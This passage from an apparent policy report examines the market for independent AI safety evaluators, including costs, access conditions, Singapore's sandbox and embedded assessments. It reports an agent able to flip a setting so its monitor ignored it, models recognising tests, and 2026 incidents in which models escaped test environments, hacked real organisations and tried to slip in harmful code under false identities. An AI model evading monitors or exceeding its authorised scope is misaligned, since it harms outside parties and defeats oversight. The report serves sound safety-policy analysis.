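At the €360,000 per release estimated earlier, £11 million (about €12.9 million) would pay evaluators to test about 36 model releases for four risks each. Better measurement might be worth more than those 36 evaluations because it could make every later test cheaper or more reliable, but only if evaluators adopt the centre's methods. The published targets include at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint projects or industry events in total, but neither target requires evaluators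 to use the results.

### The AI Security Institute

The British government also tests models itself. The AI Security Institute, part of DSIT, examines advanced models for security risks such as help with cyber attacks or weapons. Taxpayers fund it, so the developers whose models it tests are not its clients. It gets early access to models by agreement, because no British law requires developers to give it access.

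A test by the institute would be close to ideal for a small developer, but the institute chooses which models to examine and concentrates on the most advanced. It has no publicly known scheme through which small firms can request a test, and if it had one, it would probably give low priority to firms whose models are well behind the leaders.

Small developers can still use some of the institute's products. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that the institute's testing platform, Inspect, is available to anyone. Firms that use it don't have to write their own software for running evaluations.

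The AI Security Institute's grants pay for research. It awarded up to £200,000 each to 20 projects on protecting society and critical infrastructure, out of more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and non-profits. The UK government also announced a separate £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security researchers, with the same limit per project. A small firm with a good research idea might win one of these grants, but it could not use the money just to pay for an evaluation of its next product.

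### Singapore's matchmaking

Singapore began by matching companies that use AI with companies that test it. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot with IMDA in February 2025. By May they had paired 17 organisations that had deployed AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other countries or territories.

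The pilot covered applications, not the models inside them. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to use at least one language or multimodal model, be in service or about to be, and have its performance tested by an outside firm. Entries included an airport assistant, a tool for investigating money laundering and a system that summarised medical reports.

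The foundation argues that applications need their own tests because the same mistake matters more in some settings than in others. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office help desk. An application also connects the model to databases and other software, any of which can fail. This approach suits a hospital buying a chatbot, but it leaves out the harms that most concern the drafters of the EU's Code. The foundation's starter kit covers false statements, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to make the application misbehave, but it has no test for help with biological weapons or for loss of human control.

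Participants found it harder to decide what to test than to run the tests, as Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS said in comments published by the AI Verify Foundation. A tester from Guardrails AI learned that a company must carefully define both the behaviour it wants from an application and the behaviour it wants to prevent. PwC's tester found that clients' standards were often subjective, such as whether a text was engaging enough to send to a customer. A computer cannot settle such questions alone, and the organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

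These findings support the earlier estimate that most of the cost of an evaluation is specialists' time rather than computing. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that several participants also wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system.

### Who pays in the sandbox

In July 2025 the foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The sandbox introduces a deployer to suitable testers, and the deployer negotiates terms with one of them. The two then have three months to finish the tests and write a case study. The case study describes the methods, difficulties and effort, but the results stay confidential.

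The AI Verify Foundation charges nothing for its advice or introductions, but its *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) warns that testers may want to be paid, particularly if they have already done a test for free. So at least some testers in the early rounds probably covered their own costs in exchange for experience and publicity.

The same document says that the foundation and IMDA are "working towards partial funding" for deployers, with preference for tests done in Singapore. There is no public sign that they have paid any. A separate programme, the GenAI Sandbox for SMEs, helps small companies pay for a three-month trial of generative AI tools. It supports the use of AI, and IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* mentions no money for testing it.

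A firm can use the sandbox to find a serious fault without reporting it to an authority that might punish the firm, which would be difficult if the EU's AI Office were the one helping small developers. The organisers see test results only if a participant asks to share them, and a participant can exclude regulators altogether. Firms get no regulatory approval for taking part, so a good result is useful mainly for improving the product and reassuring customers.

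By May 2026 the programme had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). Roy Choudhury counts these from February 2025 in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026), so the total includes the pilot. The pilot's 17 applications and the latest group's 13 add up to 30. The programme therefore seems to have tested 17 applications in its first four months and only 13 in the following year.

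The slowdown may have occurred because companies are less interested once testers can charge, because the sandbox turns away applications that would teach the organisers nothing new, or because the pilot was new and had a fixed deadline. The later group included small firms as well as a hospital and large corporations, so size alone did not keep companies out. Three testing firms, AIDX, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan, handled eight of the 13 applications.

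In May 2026 Singapore also announced that it would accredit testing firms, a route to quality that Britain has put off. The scheme is expected to open in the third quarter. Under the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors will look at a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free, which keeps costs down for small testers, and lasts 12 months, which keeps it fairly current. A young firm with little money may still fail the financial check. The scheme covers generative AI applications, a narrower field than the whole assurance trade, which may be why Singapore could write criteria for firms sooner than Britain.

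### Demand without a duty

Governments can train evaluators and introduce them to customers, but evaluators need paid work to stay in business. At the 130 billable days a year assumed earlier, a team of five has to sell 650 days a year, or about 11 evaluations of 60 person-days each. Eight testing firms shared the 13 applications in Singapore's latest group, fewer than two each. A British research grant of £200,000 would pay for one evaluator at the earlier rate for a little over a year.

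The Ada Lovelace Institute asked people who work in AI assurance whether the market could provide enough customers without regulation. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* summarises the resulting July 2025 report. Companies have some commercial reasons to buy assurance, which can prevent an embarrassing failure, win customers' trust and show investors that a product is less likely to have expensive problems. But the interviewees thought these incentives were too weak without regulation, particularly rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. One, who worked on certifying AI audits, said the most straightforward way to build the profession would be to make audits widely mandatory.

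People who sell audits would benefit from a law that forced companies to buy them, so their view deserves somewhat less weight. But the British government, which wants the industry to grow without new rules, also describes the incentives to invest in new methods as weak.

The institute uses two car makers to show the strengths and limits of voluntary action. Volvo designed the three-point seat belt in 1959 and waived its patent rights. Other manufacturers adopted the design, and laws later required it. Volkswagen used its internal standards to hide its cars' true emissions. The institute concludes that voluntary assurance needs enforcement, and it recommends subsidies to help firms get certified.

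techUK is more confident about demand. It says that investors ask for evidence of assurance before they put money into a company, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and buyers increasingly write AI governance into contracts. In techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, it argues that the appetite exists and that the shortage is of professionals who can satisfy it. It gives no figures for how often this demand leads to a paid evaluation, and its members include firms that sell assurance.

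Whether market demand is enough depends largely on who suffers when the AI fails. An airport whose chatbot sends passengers to the wrong gate has to deal with the complaints, so it has a reason to pay for a test. But if a language model helps a stranger make a pathogen, the victims are unlikely to be the developer's customers. A company that uses the model to write marketing copy gains almost nothing from an expensive test of the model's biological knowledge and will not pay more for a model that has passed one. A small developer that paid for such a test voluntarily would have higher costs than a competitor that did not, and would gain few sales from it.

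Liability could change this by making the developer pay for harm to outsiders. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. This gives deployers a reason to ask for assurance, but they can't examine the inner workings of another company's model to test it properly. Even a strict liability rule would have a limited effect on a small developer, because a firm with €10 million in assets cannot pay for a disaster that costs billions.

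Governments can also create demand through their own purchasing, without imposing a general duty. British officials said in 2024 that they wanted to build a free self-assessment tool for AI management into government procurement. Self-assessment creates no work for outside evaluators, but a government could buy only from developers whose models an outsider has tested. Small suppliers would then need help paying for the evaluation or a way to use one evaluation for many customers. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* recommends evidence that suppliers can reuse, because it saves suppliers and buyers from paying for the same work twice.

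The EU's rules may also create customers for evaluators from outside the EU. Appendix 3.5 does not limit the work to European firms, so a London evaluator that developed its methods with British public money could work for a start-up in Paris. DSIT has commissioned research on how its plans might interact with the AI Act. Singapore's testers would find it harder to enter the EU market because most of their experience in the sandbox is with chatbots and other applications. They would have to hire specialists in weapons or cyber attacks to qualify.

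## The specialist evaluators of the most capable models

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026, from public information about the main organisations, that probably no more than a few hundred people in the world work full-time on independent safety assessments of the most capable AI models. Since then, the two best-known developers have promised to bring evaluators into their own offices, which will take up more of these people's time. A small developer that needs an evaluator under the EU's Code has to compete for the time they have left.

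### The organisations and their money

METR, which measures how long and complex a task an AI agent can finish by itself, had 21 to 50 staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. Apollo Research, which had 15 to 20, looks for deception, such as a model hiding its aims or deliberately doing badly in a test. SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking skills. Transluce, a non-profit, specialises in tests that use a model's internal calculations.

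Most of these organisations are funded by both donations and payments from developers. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models. Irregular has commercial investors, who put in $80 million in 2025, according to press reports. A charity might evaluate a small developer's model for free, but it has no financial reason to choose that developer. A company with investors wants paying clients, but it has to charge enough to satisfy the investors.

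The government institutes are larger. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million (about €77 million) a year. That is roughly 25 times what the European Commission spends annually on its evaluation contracts. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far less. Both institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

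The number of national institutes overstates how many could test a model alone. Ten belong to an international network, which has published three joint testing exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) worked out from the published reports what each member did. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing and analysis, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. In all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models.

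If there are 300 specialists and half of them run evaluations for 130 days a year, they could supply 19,500 person-days. That is enough for 325 single-risk evaluations at 60 person-days each, well above the 120 a year estimated earlier for the Code. But many of these specialists work for governments and are not for hire, and a specialist in deception cannot replace a biologist. Large developers also book the available specialists first. A small firm can therefore face a shortage even if the total looks sufficient.

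### Nine gaps in present practice

Brundage and colleagues compare outside assessment in January 2026, on nine dimensions, with the system they would like to see. Where they found no published evidence, they relied on their own experience in the field.

| Dimension | January 2026 | Mature system |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent | Standard public reports, with reasons for any redactions |
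| Access | Mostly the same as the public's | Similar to a trusted engineer's, in a secure setting |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least equal to other safety-critical industries |
| Standardisation | One-off contracts and early proposals | Agreed professional norms |
| Monitoring | Single snapshots | Continuous, with findings downgraded as systems change |
| Scope | Mainly the model's abilities | The whole organisation |
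| Scale | A few developers, voluntarily | Every leading developer |
| Independence | Dependent on developers' goodwill | Access and income secure whatever the findings |
| Maturity of the field | A few specialists and government agencies | Many evaluators, both specialist and general |

Small firms have a harder time finding an evaluator because developers sometimes don't name their outside testers in the documents they publish with a new model. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testing without saying who did it.

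A small developer gains more than a large laboratory from the same outside evaluation. An outside team with a few weeks and a modest computing budget cannot match a large laboratory's safety department, but it may be the most skilled safety team that ever examines a 60-person firm's model.

### What an evaluator sees at each level of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much an auditor sees and how much it takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues say the cost estimates are very uncertain.

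| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, with filters on and off; its written reasoning; an organisation chart and key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; computing records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
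| 3 | Years | All models and training data; any employee or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; the chips themselves; sites visited at short notice | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

After three weeks at level 1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. At level 2, it could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and that the company had followed its rules for releasing the model. At level 3, it could say that no large training run had gone unreported.

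A level 1 audit would cost about €260,000 to €520,000. The earlier estimate of €360,000 for testing one release falls within this range, but a level 1 audit also includes interviews and documents. Level 2 would cost a developer with €20 million in revenue at least 4 percent of that revenue.

A level 1 audit is more useful to a small developer than to a large one. At a large company, an auditor who has examined one model knows little about the dozens of other versions in use, including those available only to employees. Brundage and colleagues make an exception for a company that does almost nothing besides develop the audited system. Many start-ups fit that description, at least until they develop a second product.

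Auditors also need clear promises to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18 percent. The policies often used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even about actions as serious as pausing development. An auditor cannot find a company in breach of a promise worded that way. A small developer could write a short policy with a few firm limits, which would be cheaper to audit and more informative to outsiders.

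### The conditions that decide what a result is worth

Two evaluators can run the same test on the same model and produce results of very different value, because one had a month and the unfiltered model and the other had four days and a customer account. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio, Transluce and five other organisations founded in December 2025, has a standard for these conditions called AEF-1, by Stosz and colleagues. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator needs at least:

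- freedom to put any question to the model, and ideally access to its internal workings
- enough computing for repeated and exploratory tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, and it rules out payment that depends on the findings.

Access often falls short in mundane ways. Brundage and colleagues describe strict limits on questions per minute, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers who update the model halfway through. Some providers switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. Suppose a model solves 10 of 50 tasks, or 20 percent, but five of the failures were server timeouts. Its true score could be as high as 30 percent. If the danger threshold were 25 percent, the timeouts could have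 kept the model below it.

Developers also often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions. The Code requires this protection, so a small developer that signs it has to offer better terms than some large companies have offered voluntarily.

Evaluators probably complain most often about having too little time. They rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and often only days. Press reports in April 2025 said that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a forthcoming model, compared with months for GPT-4 two years earlier. The Code's suggested 20 business days would be an improvement, but still short by the standards of aviation, where certification takes months.

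A rushed test is most misleading when its result is reassuring. If an evaluator tries for four days to make a model produce a working attack and fails, that proves very little, because a criminal may keep trying for months. A success, even on the second day, proves that the model can produce one.

Developers usually settle publication rights in confidential contracts. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may not get to test the next model, and it knows this while writing the report. METR avoids one source of pressure by refusing fees, but it still needs access, which a developer can withdraw at any time.

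Adan and colleagues found something similar when they studied 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa between 2022 and 2025. They looked at who designed the tests and who controlled the computing, funding and access to models. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for these resources were at most partly independent. The sample is small and regional, but an American evaluator that runs on a developer's free credits is in much the same position.

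Evaluators also risk depending too heavily on a single client's fees. In other industries, regulators and professional bodies often see a threat to an auditor's independence when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An evaluator would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15 percent, and ten to avoid exceeding 10 percent. There are hardly that many leading developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on clients outside the leading group. Each contract with a small developer reduces the share of an evaluator's income that comes from the leading ones.

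Evaluators' staff can have conflicts of interest too, since many experts own shares in the companies where they used to work. Brundage and colleagues would bar the leader of an audit from owning shares in the audited company but let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them. A total ban might leave too few qualified people. A small developer should also ask about shares in its competitors, because an evaluator who owns part of a large laboratory might gain if a start-up is delayed.

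### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In 2026, evaluators began to work inside developers' offices. In an "embedded assessment", a developer gives outsiders much the same access to its systems, documents and staff as its employees have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The employee found that an agent could change a single setting to make the software mislabel its activity, and the monitor would then mostly ignore it. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to find this flaw.

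In the second case, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days in July and August 2026 investigating at OpenAI after its AI agents had broken into another company's network. They could not question the model involved. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators as an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access as well. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without making the same commitment.

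Some risks are hard to study without working on site. A tester who sees only the finished model cannot tell how its behaviour changed during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 became more likely to remark that it might be in a test, with the rate rising from 2 percent to more than 20 percent over one phase of training. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Working on site can also be safer for the developer, because it does not have to open its most sensitive systems to the internet.

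Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously. They would begin with how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models pursue the goals their developers intended. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluator would say whether any deletion affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board.

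In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report tensions over what embedded evaluators may publish, and doubts about whether evaluators will have enough time and information to support strong conclusions. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a company withdraw before the findings appear, as one way to calm developers' fears. Such clauses would defeat much of the purpose of the evaluations, because companies could cancel the worst reports. Readers would then see mainly the good ones and have no way to tell how many were missing.

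Anthropic has also partnered with Accenture, a large consulting firm, to set up what Kalkar and colleagues call a full-service evaluation practice. A firm of Accenture's size could train evaluators faster than a non-profit with 30 employees, and small developers might eventually be able to hire them. But under an agreement announced in December 2025, Accenture already trains its staff on Anthropic's models and sells services built on them. If the new practice evaluates those models, it will be judging a product that its parent company sells. Brundage and colleagues recommend a strict separation between auditing and consulting for this reason, and note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, slightly more for consulting than for the audit.

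Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that evaluation on developers' terms, inside developers' offices, will come to serve developers first. A hospital or bank that builds on a model needs to know how it performs in its own setting, and a report on a laboratory's internal agents will not cover that. Their criticism is fair but incomplete, because the hospital also has an interest in whether the laboratory can control its agents. The two kinds of evaluation compete mainly because there are too few people to do both.

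### Competition for evaluators' time

According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators choose projects partly by a model's expected risk and partly by what they can learn from it. Both criteria favour the largest developers. A new record-breaking model may have abilities nobody has seen before, and a finding about it will interest governments, donors and journalists. Evaluators are unlikely to find anything so striking in a start-up's model that matches last year's best.

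Embedding evaluators in AI companies will add to the pressure. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may have to move staff away from research and from testing models before release. If Anthropic and OpenAI each took five full-time evaluators who would otherwise have spent 130 days a year on evaluations, 1,300 person-days a year would be lost, enough for about 21 evaluations of a single risk or complete testing of five small developers' releases. If four more companies did the same, all six would use 30 people, a fifth of the 150 assumed earlier.

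Growing demand should draw more people into the field, but training them takes time. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting from universities, because many researchers and doctoral students there have the technical skills and would welcome the income. A specialist organisation could lead the work and hire academics for the parts that need a biologist or a statistician. This would probably help small developers soonest, because university biologists get fewer offers from large laboratories than METR does.

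Location is another obstacle. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or Britain. A European developer can hire them with some travel and a more complicated contract. A developer whose model works mainly in Kiswahili would have much more trouble getting a good test, because the people who know the language seldom control the computing power.

A small developer has some advantages in attracting evaluators, who value projects that let them try a new kind of access or analysis. A large company may refuse to show its training data or let outsiders publish freely, for fear of helping its rivals. A start-up with fewer secrets could allow both, and could let evaluators talk directly with the engineers who built the model. It could also book early and accept a date between the large laboratories' releases. None of this costs much, though a start-up whose only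 asset is an unusual training method may not want to reveal it.

The firm's finances can still deter an evaluator, who might fear a lawsuit from an angry client or from people harmed by a model it had judged safe. A large developer can promise to cover the evaluator's legal costs. The same promise from a start-up is worth less, because the company may no longer exist when the claim arrives.

### Methods made for large clients

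Large developers influence the methods as well as the timetable. The three subjects that Charnock and colleagues propose for embedded assessment suit a company with thousands of AI agents writing its code. A firm with 60 employees may have no monitoring system for evaluators to attack and no separate department for them to interview. If evaluators build their skills and contracts around large companies, small firms may pay for procedures that have little to do with their risks.

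The assurance levels were also designed with closed models in mind. Many small developers publish models whose weights anyone can download, and Brundage and colleagues say that only part of their proposal applies to such models. Filters that a user can remove do not need the same tests as filters on a company's own servers.

Even so, a small developer benefits a good deal from work that large clients have already paid for. An evaluator that has tested ten leading models for hacking skill already has working software, knows its faults, and has ten sets of scores for comparison. Brundage and colleagues expect lessons from the most advanced models to improve the tests and safeguards for less capable models that face the same risks later. The earlier estimate of the saving from ready-made tests was €144,000 per release.

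An evaluator can safely reuse an old test only if it owns the test, which a confidential contract may prevent, and if the questions have not leaked into training data. A test built for the strongest models may also be so hard that a weaker one scores zero. A zero is useful for checking whether the model is below a danger threshold, but it doesn't show how far below, which a developer planning a stronger version next year would want to know.

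Short embedded visits might also suit small firms. METR's three weeks at Anthropic took one person about 15 working days. At the €1,500 a day assumed earlier, a similar visit would cost €22,500, plus preparation and writing. Three weeks is long enough to meet most of a start-up's technical staff, and the firm might not need to build a secure remote connection. But embedding an evaluator continuously, for 220 days a year, would cost €330,000, and in a single open-plan office it would be hard to keep that person away from unrelated secrets.

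### Choosing an assessor by purpose

Not every outside check needs a well-known specialist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends first deciding the purpose of the assessment. If a model is far from any danger threshold, a limited confirmation of the developer's own work may be enough. If it is close to one, the developer may also need an assessor who uses different methods or attacks the safeguards.

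Confirmation can be fairly cheap. The assessor can repeat only the tests whose results were surprising or close to the threshold. It can also review the design of the tests without running them, which helps most early, while the developer can still change them. A review that took five person-days for each of four risks would cost €30,000 at the usual rate. A statistician and a university biologist could do much of the work, which would leave METR and SecureBio free for riskier models. But a review on paper will not reveal faults that appear only when the tests run.

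Choosing by purpose leaves the developer in control of the testing. A developer could conclude from its own tests that its model was far from the threshold, then buy only a light check of those tests. If the tests had missed a dangerous ability, the check might miss it too. The risk is greatest at a small firm with no safety specialists, because its first measurement is likely to be the weakest.

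The Code also limits the savings, because Appendix 3.5 calls for evaluators to test the model. A signatory that is not exempt cannot satisfy it with a document review. A small developer could still use a cheap review during training to correct its own tests and find out which risks need a specialist. It could then book that specialist months before the release, when the large laboratories may not yet have taken all the available time.

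## The evaluation failures of 2026

In 2026 several AI models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all confirmed cases in tests involving the security company Irregular, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate case in its own testing. All these tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models could leave the simulation because their machines had internet access.

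### The disclosures

The first disclosure concerned a test with no outside evaluator. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. This happened during OpenAI's internal evaluations, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which had supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations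 that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August and attributed it to an error in the test environment. Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of its models internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to the weblog of programmer Simon Willison (2026). Rankiteo (2026), a site that rates companies' cybersecurity, also attributes Google's case to a configuration error.

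Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. While gathering material for an outside review in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a test built by the same partner. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The earliest of the four incidents therefore happened about six months before either company noticed anything wrong.

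In an August blog post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular said that the internet access was unintentional and that all the disclosures concerned the same issue, which came from a single test scenario. Its staff had invented a company name for that scenario without realising that it matched a real web address. The claim of a single scenario does not fit Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Irregular also said it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google's confirmation came only in September.

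Irregular's postmortem gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that outside readers could not check any of it, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

AISI's case was different because it had deliberately given its AI agents internet access, so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. Its general security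 monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

### Where the fault lay

Irregular made the most basic error by leaving a connection open on machines meant for an isolated test. Its schedule also left little time to catch mistakes. Irregular says a typical job involves thousands of simulations or more and takes 48 to 72 hours, whereas the EU's Code suggests 20 business days. Irregular puts the rate of incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run. At a rate of one in 10,000, an evaluation with 5,000 runs would have a 39 percent chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.9999^5,000). If exactly one occurred, a reviewer who read 100 of the transcripts at random would have a 2 percent chance of finding it.

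Anthropic accepts part of the blame. It says either company could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or read more transcripts afterwards. The affected runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching would have had time to step in. Anthropic also didn't specify in its instructions which systems were off limits. In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's own containment, monitoring and rules for approving tests with weaker safeguards.

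AISI knew about the internet connection but misjudged the risk. It had considered open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had no live monitoring designed for the test. Errors in some instructions led agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

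The models' behaviour contributed too. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly. When Anthropic recreated one of these situations in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic still believes none of its incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

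Outside evaluators deserve only part of the blame, because developers trained the models and commissioned most of the tests, and one of them wrote the misleading instructions. Testing in-house would not remove the danger, since OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from a test that OpenAI ran itself.

### Changes since July

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It also paused some training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards.

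OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it decides on requests for internet access. It also plans to set clearer expectations for isolation, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. AISI is restricting internet access in its hacking tests, as it already did in its other tests, and adding live monitoring. It has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Irregular has promised clearer setup documents, more manual review and a white paper on safe testing.

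There are few evaluators, and the investigations take up their time. METR has agreed to examine Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, and AISI wants METR to review its case as well. METR is small, so it can do few other evaluations in the meantime.

### The Code's criteria

Both evaluators would probably have met the qualification criteria in Appendix 3.5. Both had the required expertise, and ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular's clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

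The criteria on information security and confidentiality mainly protect the developer's model and secrets, but these incidents put outsiders at risk because the model could reach their systems. Irregular could say it had no evidence that any customer's data had leaked, even though a model had entered an unrelated company's database during one of its tests. The AI Office could interpret "suitable information security" to include the isolation of tests, but even a careful review of an evaluator's general security could miss an open connection in a single scenario.

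Other parts of the Code make isolation more important, because a model with professional hacking tools and few safeguards can do more harm if it escapes.

The Code also makes a test harder to supervise, because the developer can't store or analyse the questions and answers without the evaluator's permission. The two sides could agree to show the developer only a list of the outside addresses that the test machines contact. The developer could then spot an open connection without seeing the questions.

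A more useful criterion would require the evaluator to show, shortly before the first run of each test, that the environment was isolated or that a named person had approved specific internet access. Irregular might then have found its error, and AISI would have had to reconsider a decision it had made for weaker models.

### What to check before hiring

A developer can cover most of these problems in the contract.

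| Check | What to ask for | Experience in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A connection test on every machine before the first run and after every change | Irregular's machines had internet access that neither it nor Anthropic knew about |
| Live monitoring | A person or program that watches every run, including at night | AISI noticed the problem after three days |
| Stop procedure | Written conditions for stopping, and someone on each side with the power to do it | AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of the alert |
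| Liability | Agreement on who compensates outsiders, and proof of insurance | The companies would not discuss possible legal action |
| Incident reporting | Notice within a day, including of faults found at other clients | AISI told OpenAI six days after the alert |

Isolation matters most because it works even if the model behaves badly and nobody is watching. An engineer with no AI experience can check it by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine. If the model needs extra software, the evaluator can install it in advance or allow connections to a short list of addresses. The test becomes somewhat less realistic, and the evaluator should say so in its report.

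Clear instructions are easy to give, but they don't reliably keep a model within bounds. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had said which systems they could attack. According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions did specify the permitted systems, and some agents still went beyond them.

Monitoring is harder to arrange. Irregular points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary security software raises too many alarms. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that a company should have solved this before selling such tests. Keeping one person on watch throughout a 72-hour test takes nine eight-hour shifts, which would cost €13,500 at the €1,500 a day assumed earlier. Software can do part of the work, but a developer should ask what the software checks. One of Anthropic's newer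 monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

Liability is the least settled issue. None of the four companies answered questions about whether the affected organisations were considering legal action, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Suppose a contract limits the evaluator's liability to its €90,000 fee for evaluating one risk, and a model causes €1 million of damage to an outsider. The outsider might try to recover the other €910,000 from the developer. A large company could pay that from its ordinary budget, but a start-up might go bankrupt.

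### The small client's position

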